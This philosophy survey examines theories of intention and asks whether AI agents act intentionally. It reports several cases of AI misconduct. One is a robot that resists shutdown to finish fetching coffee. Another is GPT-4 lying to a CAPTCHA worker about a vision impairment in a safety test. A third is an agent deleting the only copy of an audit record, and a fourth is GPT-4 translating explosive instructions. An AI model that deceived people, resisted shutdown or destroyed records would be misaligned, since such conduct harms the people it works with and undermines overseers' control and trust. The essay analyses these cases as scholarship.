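The legal scholar John Mikhail used Goldman's act-trees to study moral judgments more directly. His main examples are two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the man is not. Mikhail explains this by proposing that we unconsciously work out the structure of each action, with the means and the end on the main stem of the tree and side effects on branches. Here is a simplified drawing of the two trees.

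```
THE SWITCH

saves the five                      kills the man
   |  causal                            |  causal
   |                                makes the trolley hit the man
   |                                    |  causal
   +------------------------------------+
   |
turns the trolley onto the side track
   |  causal
throws the switch

THE FOOTBRIDGE

saves the five
   |  causal
stops the trolley                   kills the man
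   |  causal                            |  causal
   +------------------------------------+
   |
makes the trolley hit the man
   |  causal
pushes the man off the footbridge
```

The killing is on a side branch in both trees. The person who pushes the man off the footbridge needs his body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die, so the closeness problem returns. Mikhail deals with it by looking lower in the tree, where pushing the man without his consent counts as battery. This battery is on the main stem in the footbridge case, whereas at the switch the man's being hit is on the side branch with his death. This resembles Quinn's proposal in replacing the intended death with something that the agent plainly intends to do to the victim. Unlike Quinn, Mikhail can use the replacement to predict people's judgments without having to show that those judgments are right.

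But the prediction depends on the accuracy of the trees, and a theorist could draw a tree to fit the judgment he wants to explain. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, therefore developed a way to test trees with linguistic probes, which use people's responses to sentences about an action to infer how they represent it. Sentences with "by" and "in order to" are well suited to this. Someone who accepts "she saved the five by turning the trolley" but rejects the reverse places turning the trolley lower on the tree. If he also accepts "she turned the trolley in order to save the five" but not "she turned the trolley in order to kill the man", he places the saving on the main stem and the killing on a branch.

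Levine and colleagues ran six studies. The first tested their trees for two classic moral dilemmas, and the answers supported the trees overall, with some results they hadn't predicted. They used the next three studies to try to explain those results. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case to show that new experiments could settle disputes about how people represent an action. In the sixth, they argued that their method captures these representations better than a rival one.

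If the method works, it gives psychologists evidence about a tree that is independent of the moral judgment they want to explain. But this evidence only shows how readers interpret the story. They might all put the killing on a side branch and be wrong about what a real bystander intended, particularly if she had always hated the man on the side track. Moral judgment may also influence their answers. The Knobe effect gives some reason to wonder whether readers who disapprove of the bystander would be quicker to say that she turned the trolley "in order to" kill him. Psychologists could test this by varying how bad the side effect is, while keeping the causes and stated aims the same, and checking whether people's answers still fit the same tree.

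## Formal methods for inferring what a machine intends

Computer scientists began using Goldman's ideas in the 1980s because they wanted programs that could work out what their users were trying to do. More recent researchers have asked when a program itself intends a result, and have tried to answer with the mathematics of causation.

### Keeping Tom out of the mail file

Suppose someone asks a help program how to set the permissions on her mail file so that only faculty members can read it, and adds that she wants to stop Tom from reading it. The program could give her the command, but that won't keep Tom out if he manages the computer system, because file permissions don't apply to the system manager. A helpful colleague would tell her this, and to do so he has to see that she expects to keep Tom out *by* setting the permissions.

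Martha Pollack's 1986 paper *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* described SPIRIT, a program that inferred users' plans in order to answer their questions. Earlier programs that inferred plans assumed that the user and the program shared the same beliefs about what leads to what, so they had no principled way to respond when a plan rested on a mistake. Pollack treated a plan as a state of mind made up of beliefs and intentions, so someone can plan to find out how Kathy is feeling by ringing the hospital even if Kathy has already gone home.

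Pollack took generation, the main relation between the acts in a plan, directly from Goldman. In her mail program, typing the delete command generates deleting the current message, which may in turn generate cleaning out one's mail file. Once the user has typed the command, she has nothing more to do. Pollack contrasted generation with *enablement*. Making message 15 the current message enables the user to delete it by typing the delete command, but she still has to type it. Pollack also followed Goldman in treating generation as a relation between particular acts rather than act-types. She remarked that when she typed the delete command in her paper, she deleted nothing, because she wasn't typing it to a mail program.

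In what Pollack calls a *simple plan*, the agent believes that each act generates the next. If we leave out the times, an agent G has a simple plan to do αₙ by doing α₁ and the acts after it when four conditions hold:

```
BEL(G, EXEC(αᵢ))          G believes she can do each act
BEL(G, GEN(αᵢ, αᵢ₊₁))     G believes each act will generate the next
INT(G, αᵢ)                G intends to do each act
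INT(G, by(αᵢ, αᵢ₊₁))      G intends to do each next act by doing the one before
```

This is very close to Goldman's action plan, though Goldman starts from a want, whereas Pollack speaks of intentions. In the example, α₁ is setting the permissions and α₂ is preventing Tom from reading the file.

Either kind of belief can conflict with the program's information. If the system has no setting for faculty members only, the user can't do α₁, and the program might suggest that she move the file into a directory with a password. If she can set the permissions but this won't keep Tom out, α₁ won't generate α₂, and Pollack calls the plan *ill-formed*. We can therefore ask whether the user can do the first act, whether she can achieve her goal at all, and whether the first act would generate the goal. Only one of the eight combinations of answers is contradictory, because she can achieve the goal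 if she can do the first act and it would generate the goal.

A good answer also depends on why the user is mistaken. The program's own belief is that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out if he is neither in the group nor the system manager. If the user doesn't know that Tom is the system manager, the program should tell her that he is. If she knows this but thinks that permissions apply to everyone outside the group, it should tell her that they don't apply to him. SPIRIT finds the second explanation by dropping the condition about the system manager from its own belief and attributing the rest to the user.

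Suppose instead that Tom is a faculty member and the user knows it. Then no obvious belief would explain why she expects to keep him out by letting the faculty read the file. Pollack calls such a question *incoherent*, and distinguishes it from a question that rests on an intelligible mistake. Her other example is someone who asks how to stand on his head because he wants to talk to Kathy. Anscombe had made a similar point about a man who goes upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the cellar. We don't understand either man until we can see how he connects what he is doing with what he wants.

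SPIRIT was a demonstration, and Pollack gave it only enough knowledge to handle a few key examples. She returned to the subject in "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes", a chapter of *Intentions in communication* (1990). Konolige and Pollack emphasised in *Ascribing Plans to Agents* that an observer may have to withdraw a conclusion about someone's plan after learning more. They therefore let the observer state reasons for preferring one interpretation of the plan to another.

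### Basic-level actions

Pollack's simple plans have no steps that come one after another, so they can't describe cooking a meal. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner extended her approach to two people working together in their theory of SharedPlans. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) then revised the theory to cover larger groups and incomplete plans. In its main example, Kate and Dan make dinner together, with Kate making the appetizer, Dan making lasagna, and both making the dessert.

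For Grosz and Kraus, a *recipe* for an action is a set of smaller actions that, under the right conditions, amount to doing it. We can expand the recipe for making dinner into recipes for its parts, then for their parts, until we reach what Grosz and Kraus call *basic-level actions*. This gives a tree with making dinner at the top and basic-level actions at the ends of its branches. It looks like one of Goldman's act-trees, but its branches can also be successive steps, or steps that different people take.

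Grosz and Kraus assume that an agent can perform a basic-level action at will if the conditions are right. They credit this assumption to Pollack and don't define basic-level actions any further. They also assume that agents are never wrong about which actions are basic-level. Philosophers have struggled to define basic actions, but an engineer can just list them. Someone building a kitchen robot, for example, can decide that closing its gripper is basic-level and chopping an onion is not.

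Grosz and Kraus use this list to define intention. An agent intends a basic-level action if she believes that she can do it and is committed to doing it. She intends a complex action if she has a complete plan that specifies the basic-level actions involved, or if she has a partial plan and a complete plan for filling it in. So Kate can intend to make mushroom puffs even if all she knows about making them is that she could ring her mother for a recipe.

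Grosz and Kraus require the plan for filling in the partial plan to be complete, because if it could be partial too, Kate would need a further plan for completing that plan, and so on forever. This is much like the regress about the Gibson, in which someone knows how to do each thing only by doing another. Grosz and Kraus stop their regress in the same way, by requiring that the agent already has a complete plan for something.

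Grosz and Kraus also require an agent to believe that she will succeed in anything she intends to do. Davidson's man with the carbon copies doesn't believe he will succeed, so under this requirement he would not intend to make ten copies. Grosz and Kraus admit that the requirement is too strong and say they would prefer the agent to believe only that her chance of success is above some threshold, but they had not found a suitable way to compute it.

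These definitions are meant to guide people who design agents. An engineer who builds a robot with an explicit list of commitments can find out what it intends by reading the list. Many current systems have no such list, because their behaviour comes from training. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for frameworks that describe agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Such frameworks usually take intention as a primitive notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that could apply to a trained system.

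### What a definition for algorithms should do

Lawyers have a practical interest in such a definition, since many offences require intent. Hal Ashton proposed seven requirements in 2022 for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. In the summary by Ward and colleagues, they are roughly as follows:

- An agent can intend only results that it foresees its actions might cause.
- A result it directly intends need not be likely.
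- What counts is what the agent believes about causes and effects.
- An agent can intend a result and fail to bring it about.
- If it directly intends a result, it directly intends the steps it must bring about first.
- It can *indirectly* intend a side effect that it doesn't want.
- It can intend a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ashton's second requirement is consistent with Davidson's view of the carbon copies, but not with the stricter rule of Grosz and Kraus. Its legal purpose is to ensure that someone who fires at a distant enemy doesn't escape a charge of attempted murder because he was a poor shot.

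The sixth requirement concerns cases like that of a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but Ashton thinks he indirectly intends their murder. Ward and colleagues define only *direct* intent, which requires that the agent wants the result for its own sake or as a means, so on their definition the bomber doesn't intend the deaths. Their definition leaves room for a court to convict him, as Anscombe left room to blame the hired man, but the court would need a category other than direct intent.

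### Would another action have been just as good?

Ward and colleagues base their definition on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

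Let *a* be the action that the agent chose, *a′* an alternative and *o* the outcome. We compare two expected values:

```
value of a   ≤   value of a′ with o guaranteed
```

If this is true, and it would be false without the guarantee, then the agent chose *a* over *a′* in order to get *o*.

In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knows it will. Suppose Bob would get the insurance money whether or not he started a fire. He would no longer want to burn down his garage, so he intends to collect the insurance. Now suppose Alice's car would be destroyed whatever he did. He would still have the same reason to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

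The test also gives the right answer about a robot surgeon that operates on a patient with a brain tumour. The patient has a small chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it, and he dies in surgery. The robot intended his survival, because it would have had no reason to operate if withholding surgery would have saved him. It did not intend his death, because guaranteeing that he would die without surgery would not make withholding it any better.

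Means count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. The robot could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway. Under the definition, therefore, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee resists intentionally. This is why the definition interests AI safety researchers, many of whom worry that a system with a harmless goal could adopt harmful means.

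Ward and colleagues draw these cases as *causal graphs*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. They work with a kind of graph called a structural causal influence model, which also has a variable for the agent's decision and variables for what it values, its utilities. Here is Bob's graph:

```
Bob's decision ---> insurance payment ---> Bob's utility
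      |
      +-----------> Alice's car
```

They prove that an agent intends an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. The insurance payment is on such a path, but the car is not. Being on a path isn't enough, because the outcome might make too little difference. They also prove that for any graph with such a path, we can choose the numbers so that the agent intends the outcome.

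### The nervous nephew

Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example to argue that the graph should represent the agent's own beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Because Louis believes that the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, his graph needs one variable for his uncle's death and another for the pedestrian's, and only his uncle's death affects his utility. Ward and colleagues conclude that he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so.

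This explains Louis's mistake about the pedestrian as we would explain Hamlet's mistake about Polonius. But philosophers also used the story as an example of causal deviance, and it is less clear that the definition handles that. Suppose we treat Louis's setting out for his uncle's house as the decision, and give the graph a single variable for his uncle's death, however it comes about. If his uncle were certain to die anyway, Louis would have stayed at home. So he set out in order to cause his uncle's death, and he did cause it. The definition therefore seems to imply that he killed his uncle intentionally, which is wrong. The problem is that it tests for the reasons behind a decision without checking how the decision led to the result. We could separate death by accident from death as planned, but then we would be adding Goldman's requirement that things go roughly as the agent expected.

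### Several reasons and several chances

The simple test fails when someone acts for several reasons. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. None of these reasons would be enough on its own. Giving also puts her on a newsletter's mailing list, which she doesn't care about.

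Suppose that each benefit is worth 4 to Alice and that her donation costs 5. Giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she kept her money but got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 4, so no single benefit passes the test. If she kept her money and got two of them, she would have 8, which is at least as good as giving. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a *set* of outcomes that passes and that contains no smaller set that passes. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair. The newsletter doesn't belong to any such set, because removing it from a set that passes always leaves a smaller set that also passes.

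A second refinement concerns chance. A spy uses signals to send enemy submarines into a minefield, which may be to their east or west. He intentionally sends them in whichever direction the minefield lies. Sometimes his signal doesn't get through and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield, he wanted this result but didn't intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever he did.

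So the definition has to say in which *settings* the agent intends an outcome, where a setting fixes everything that chance decides. The full version compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, Y a set of variables and W the settings in which we fix them:

```
E_π [ΣU]   ≤   E_π′ [ΣU, with Y set to its value under π in W]
```

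The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative if, only in the settings W, the variables in Y took the values its own policy would have given them. Both Y and W must be as small as possible. W doesn't need to include the setting with the random submarine, because the spy's signal makes no difference there.

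Ward and colleagues built on a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. According to Ward and colleagues, this definition first identifies the variables that an agent intends to *influence*, using much the same comparison. On this test the robot surgeon intends to influence whether the patient lives, but the test doesn't establish which result it intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also required that the intended outcome be possible under the agent's policy and that no other possible outcome be better for the agent.

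Ward and colleagues object with the example of a program that recommends videos and gets a reward when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward, though the program can't cause this. On the older definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the case where she falls asleep, since that is the best outcome. But the program intends her to watch when its recommendation makes her watch, not when she is asleep. The objection is convincing, because it is hard to see how anything could *intentionally cause* a result it couldn't affect.

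### Changing the world and watching what happens

To apply these definitions, we need to know what an agent believes and values, and with a trained system we often don't. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based only on behaviour. We change the world so that the outcome is guaranteed, and if the agent then does something else, it intended the outcome. They keep the condition that the set of outcomes must be as small as possible.

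Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however we change the world, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions, and the behavioural definition applies to many simple systems. For example, if we warm a room with a second heater, a thermostat switches the boiler off, so by this definition it intended to warm the room. They accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate to talk of intentions the better we can describe the system as maximising some utility.

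Their first test case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on this version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin.

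During training, the two agents could have behaved identically on a level with the coin at the end. An observer would have been correct to say that both were getting the coin by running to the right. Moving the coin separates the description "getting the coin" from "reaching the end". But Ward and colleagues point out that it isn't feasible to check every smaller set of outcomes, so the definition can't be applied in full even in a simple game.

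They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

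In another exchange, the researchers instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model hinted at a long yellow fruit for breakfast. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when he mentioned an apple. The researchers then told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered him towards "monkey" first, and towards "banana" once he had said it. By the definition, getting him to say "monkey" was an intended means.

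In the last, less successful example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped helping when he said he already knew.

Ward and colleagues give two explanations. Perhaps the model hadn't identified the French text as instructions for making C-4 until the user named the explosive, just as Louis hadn't identified the pedestrian as his uncle. Or perhaps it had identified the text all along, but gave more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4 explicitly. On the first explanation, the model didn't intend to teach the user to make C-4. On the second, it may have.

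In CoinRun, the researchers could move the coin and leave the rest of the level alone. But to tell a language model that an outcome had already happened, they had to add a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence introduced a word that could affect the answer for other reasons. A useful control would have the user name C-4 but say that he doesn't know how to make it. If the model still refuses, then his knowledge wasn't what made the difference. The same worry applies to the ambulance, though less strongly. Ward and colleagues present these exchanges as demonstrations and don't report how often the model's answer changed when they repeated them.

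### Degrees of intention

The definition by Ward and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer about whether an outcome was intended. But when a self-driving car hits someone, investigators may have only a record of one drive, much of which was up to chance, and may want to know how strong the evidence of intention is. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two quantities for this purpose, "agency" and the "intention quotient". He applies them to agents that make decisions under uncertainty, and uses them after an event to help determine who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

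A simple example shows how such a measure could work. Suppose the car could have made the probability of hitting a pedestrian anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its driving made it 0.8. The car had a lot of control over the result, since the range is 0.8 wide, and it went seven-eighths of the way from the safest choice to the most dangerous one ((0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875). If the range had been only 0.78 to 0.81, we could infer very little about its intention from the same drive, because the car could hardly have avoided the danger.

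A high score on this measure doesn't show that the car was aiming at the pedestrian. It may have been taking the quickest route to a hospital, which was also the most dangerous. To distinguish these explanations, we would have to look at other situations, such as one in which the quickest route is empty. Cano Córdoba's analysis therefore generates counterfactual scenarios to add to the evidence from the original drive.

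### The deleted audit record

An agent that manages a computer deletes a large file to free disk space. The file was also the only copy of an audit record. The agent assigns a utility of 10 to free space, −1 to deleting a file, and 0 to losing the record. Did it intend to destroy the record?

Deleting the file is worth 10 − 1 = 9. We compare this with leaving the file alone, and guarantee different outcomes in turn.

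| What we guarantee if the agent leaves the file alone | Value of leaving it alone | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The space is free | 10 | Yes |
| The record is gone | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but the free space is enough by itself |

So the agent intended to free the space but not to destroy the record. This seems right, and it matches what Goldman would say if only freeing the space were in the agent's plan. If the agent had also stood to gain 10 from the loss of the record, deleting the file would have been worth 19. Neither outcome alone would then be enough to make keeping the file the better choice, but both together would make keeping it worth 20, so the agent would have intended both.

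The answer is the same whether the agent knew the file was a record and didn't care, or didn't know. If it didn't know, its own graph wouldn't include the record. Ashton's sixth requirement would distinguish these cases, since only an agent that knew could have indirectly intended the loss.

The table assumes that the free space and the loss of the record are separate effects of the deletion. But someone could also draw the graph with a single variable for the file's being gone, and call it "file deleted and record destroyed":

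```
SEPARATE VARIABLES

agent deletes ---> space is free ---> utility
      |
      +----------> record is gone

ONE VARIABLE

agent deletes ---> file deleted and record destroyed ---> space is free ---> utility
```

In the second graph, the agent, the computer and all the numbers are the same as before. Suppose we guarantee the middle variable while the agent does nothing. The file vanishes for some other reason, the space becomes free, and the agent gets 10 with nothing deducted. This is better than 9, so the agent intended the middle variable as a means. Since that variable is the destruction of the record, the agent intended to destroy the record.

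The second graph may look like a trick, because a record can disappear while its file stays the same size, for instance if someone overwrites it with zeros, and a file can disappear while another copy of the record survives. So perhaps we should use separate variables whenever one outcome could occur without the other. This rule gives the better answer here, but the terror bomber could use it too. Civilians can seem dead without being dead, so she could ask for separate variables and say that she didn't intend their deaths. We therefore still face the closeness problem when we decide how to draw the graph.

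The rule is also too strict for Hamlet and Louis. Nobody could kill the man behind the arras without killing Polonius, whatever we changed about the world, because they were the same man. We need two variables only because Hamlet believed there were two men, or at least didn't know there was only one.

This suggests using the same variables as the agent, and Ward and colleagues say that the observer's graph has to match the agent's. But we can't use the test to check whether the graphs match, because we have to draw a graph before we can apply it. The test identifies which variables in that graph gave the agent a reason to act. Whoever chose the variables has already decided whether "deleted the file" and "destroyed the record" are one outcome or two, so that choice plays the role that descriptions play in Anscombe's account.

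## Whether a language-model agent acts intentionally, and what its basic actions would be

Ward and colleagues' test gave a plausible answer about the deleted audit record, but its behavioural version also implies that a thermostat has intentions. We could therefore accept the answer and still doubt that the agent did anything intentionally. According to Davidson, an event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description. If nothing a language-model agent does is intentional under any description, it never acts, and it destroyed the record only in the sense that a landslide destroys a house.

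Calling the program an "agent" doesn't settle whether it acts intentionally, because computer scientists use the word very broadly. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, criticises Floridi and Sanders's definition, which counts anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that this includes both a man and an earthquake. Van Lier would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

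*Active Inference* (2026) takes its definition of agency from Davidson. On this definition, an agent's actions are intentional and rational, and its mental states causally explain them. The paper adds that a model of the world guarantees such explanations, because it connects the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions to its actions. But Davidson's climber, whose wish to let go made his grip loosen, shows that a causal explanation is not enough to make an action intentional. To apply the definition to a language model, we also first need to know whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions.

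### Beliefs, desires and a bullet-point plan

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. They are confident that language models have the representations. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second program to identify, from the model's internal activity, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model played those games just as well, so it had not simply memorised its training games.

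Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about the dispositions to act. A language model without tools only produces text, but they see no reason why a person whose whole life consisted of writing couldn't have beliefs and desires. Agents that write software provide better evidence. Such an agent breaks a large goal into smaller ones, writes code in several files, runs tests, and tries something else when a test fails. It often writes a bullet-point plan and then follows it. It is natural to say that the agent has beliefs about the code, wants to meet the user's specification, and intends to carry out its plan.

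They also mention several features that weaken this case. The agent gets its goals from the user and starts each session with no memory of the last. Its training, its standing instructions and the user's request all influence what it does, with no clear order of priority. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change its behaviour substantially, which makes it hard to see the agent as pursuing one goal by various means.

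An agent can, it seems, act intentionally even if its goals come from someone else. Anscombe's hired man fills the cistern because it is his job, but he still fills it intentionally, and would do so even if he had forgotten yesterday's pumping. Instability is a more serious problem for attributing intentions, as Goldstein and Levinstein agree. If someone says he intends to turn on the light, but wanders off when we ask him in slightly different words, we will doubt that he intended to turn it on.

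Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session may involve a different agent, so the one that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in a poem written on Monday. This would explain changes between sessions, but not why an agent loses track of a task partway through. Alternatively, a model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it differently in different sessions, but almost any behaviour would fit a goal that broad. They leave the question open.

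*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a more confident answer, arguing that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all of the theories it considers. On some of these theories, having a belief is just being disposed to behave and think in certain ways. Other philosophers think a believer must also be disposed to have conscious experiences. They could accept everything Goldstein and Levinstein say about coding agents and still deny that the agents believe anything.

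### A single desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately chooses a theory on which a model can easily qualify as having beliefs and desires. He follows Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has them if treating it as though it does lets us predict much of its behaviour, and we have no other feasible way to predict it. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv. He then asked where Balzac's bride was on the wedding day, and where Sally should go if she wants to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. ChatGPT answered "Berdychiv" both times. We could have predicted these answers by supposing that it believed Balzac was married there, and it is hard to see how else we could have predicted them.

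But Dennett also tells us not to attribute more than our predictions require. A chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone, so Frankish credits it only with a desire to play the "chat game", in which the player gives cooperative replies to whatever text arrives. He compares it to a chess computer that wants only to play chess. On his view, making a move in this game is the only type of intentional action a chatbot performs. He rejects the idea that its goal is to predict the next word, which is what developers train models to do, because we would need to attribute extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words to it before we could predict anything.

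Frankish was writing about chatbots, but his reasoning seems to support attributing more desires to a model that has tools. He credits people with more than a desire to play the chat game because what they say fits with the rest of what they do. An agent may write that it will run the tests, run them, and then edit the code when one fails. To predict the edit, we have to suppose that it wants the tests to pass. Frankish could reply that the agent is playing a larger game, in which it completes tasks. But he allows that a player can also want the means to playing well. An agent that wants to free disk space as a means to completing its task can therefore do so intentionally, even if completing tasks is the only thing it wants for its own sake.

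*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a case that is difficult for Frankish's view, even though it involves little tool use. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The paper suggests that, in a limited sense, the model had something like an intention to deceive him. We would hardly have predicted the excuse from a desire to give cooperative and truthful replies.

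More than one set of beliefs and desires may also predict an agent's behaviour equally well. If we know that a dog wants food, we can learn from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model we are often uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs. An agent that deletes a file might want to free up space and believe that the file is useless, or want to destroy the record and believe that this is the only copy.

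### Sampling and choosing

Some critics reject this whole approach, arguing that successful predictions don't show that a system really has beliefs and desires. Keshet (2026) makes this objection to Dennett in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Keshet argues that this is not choosing, because the model doesn't weigh the alternatives as reasons or commit itself to one of them. He also argues that the model's states are not about anything for the model itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way, whereas a person's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to that person. He concludes that language models are not morally responsible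 for anything.

This argument depends on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. Randomness matters little to the argument, because engineers can have the software always take the most probable token, and Keshet would not say that the model had then begun to choose. Randomness also does not rule out intention. If two switches work the same light and a man tosses a coin to decide between them, he still turns on the light intentionally.

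Moral responsibility also requires more than intentional action does. Keshet thinks a responsible agent must be able to regard her actions as her own and answer for them. A toddler can't do much of this, but she can intentionally reach for a biscuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a simpler case from Harry Frankfurt, a spider walking across a table. The spider controls its leg movements, and they have a purpose for it, so it acts in a fairly weak sense. A language-model agent might act in this weak sense without being responsible for anything. Keshet could reply that even the spider has purposes of its own, while a model has only those we read into it. But Dennett's followers deny this, and the facts about sampling don't settle the question.

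Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that speakers need to mean something by their words. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. They argue that a model can't have such an intention because it processes tokens, which need not be units of meaning, and encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind is meant. They think that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict a token, since that is what developers train it to do.

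Their claim about "bat" seems true only of the first stage of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later stages adjust the encoding of each word to the words around it, so "bat" can have one encoding in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. We also can't simply infer a system's goals from the process that produced it. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but someone who eats a peach needn't intend to have children.

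The argument from meaning also applies less directly to commands than to conversation. If an agent writes a command to delete a file, the computer deletes the file that the command names, whatever the agent meant, if it meant anything. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about an agent's messages, we still have to ask whether the agent deleted the file intentionally.

Other philosophers think that a language model is the wrong thing to call an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examine how models work and what developers add to make them more like agents, and conclude that the models are not agents. Van Lier proposes that a model and its user together form one collaborative agent, in which the model is a dependent part. A chatbot writes nothing without a prompt, and the user has to judge and correct what it writes. Van Lier's proposal fits someone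 drafting a letter with a chatbot well. It fits less well when an agent works for hours after a single request, because the user may not know about the command that erases the record.

### Would it know what it was doing?

Anscombe would require an agent that acts intentionally to have practical knowledge of what it is doing. Shepherd and Carter quote and reject a strict version of this requirement, on which an agent that intentionally deletes a file must know that it is deleting the file and that it is doing so intentionally. Nobody seems to have argued in detail that a language model meets or fails this requirement.

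Zhang and Varshney (2025) come closest in *Conceptualizing Agency*, though they are mainly concerned with people who use AI tools, such as an artist who can't say why the program shaded a robot's arm as it did. They claim that an AI system that explains itself only simulates giving reasons, because people learn to give reasons in a community of conscious beings who share a world of meaning. They give little argument that only conscious beings could learn to give reasons.

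A coding agent's plan works in one respect like the shopping list in Anscombe's example. If the agent plans to make a test pass and the test fails, it changes the code, not the plan. But a thermostat also changes the room to fit its setting, and nobody thinks it knows what it is doing. The agent may learn from its tools that a file is gone, but this is knowledge from observation, like the man's knowledge of the shadow on the rockery. An Anscombean would ask whether the agent knew, without looking at the result, that it was deleting the file.

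*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether a language model acts intentionally. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When they asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. They then repeated the test, but also added a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

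The model's first answer seems to reject Anscombe's question "Why?" The model had not written the word in either test, so it was wrong when it accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked for traces of an earlier state to find out whether it had meant the word, whereas the man at the pump knows that he is pumping without looking for traces of a plan. The same paper stresses that the model's ability to check its earlier states is highly unreliable.

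Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated a related experiment with large open-source models, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's activity and ask whether it notices anything. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what. They often named a common, concrete thing unrelated to the added pattern. Anscombe would not count this as practical knowledge, which is knowledge of an action under a description. Someone who knows only that she is doing something odd doesn't yet know that she is deleting a file.

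### Tokens and muscles

Suppose a language-model agent has wants and beliefs. On Goldman's definition, its basic actions would be the things it would do just because it wanted to, without relying on knowledge of how to do them by doing something else. Philosophers don't seem to have applied this definition to such agents, so the application that follows is tentative.

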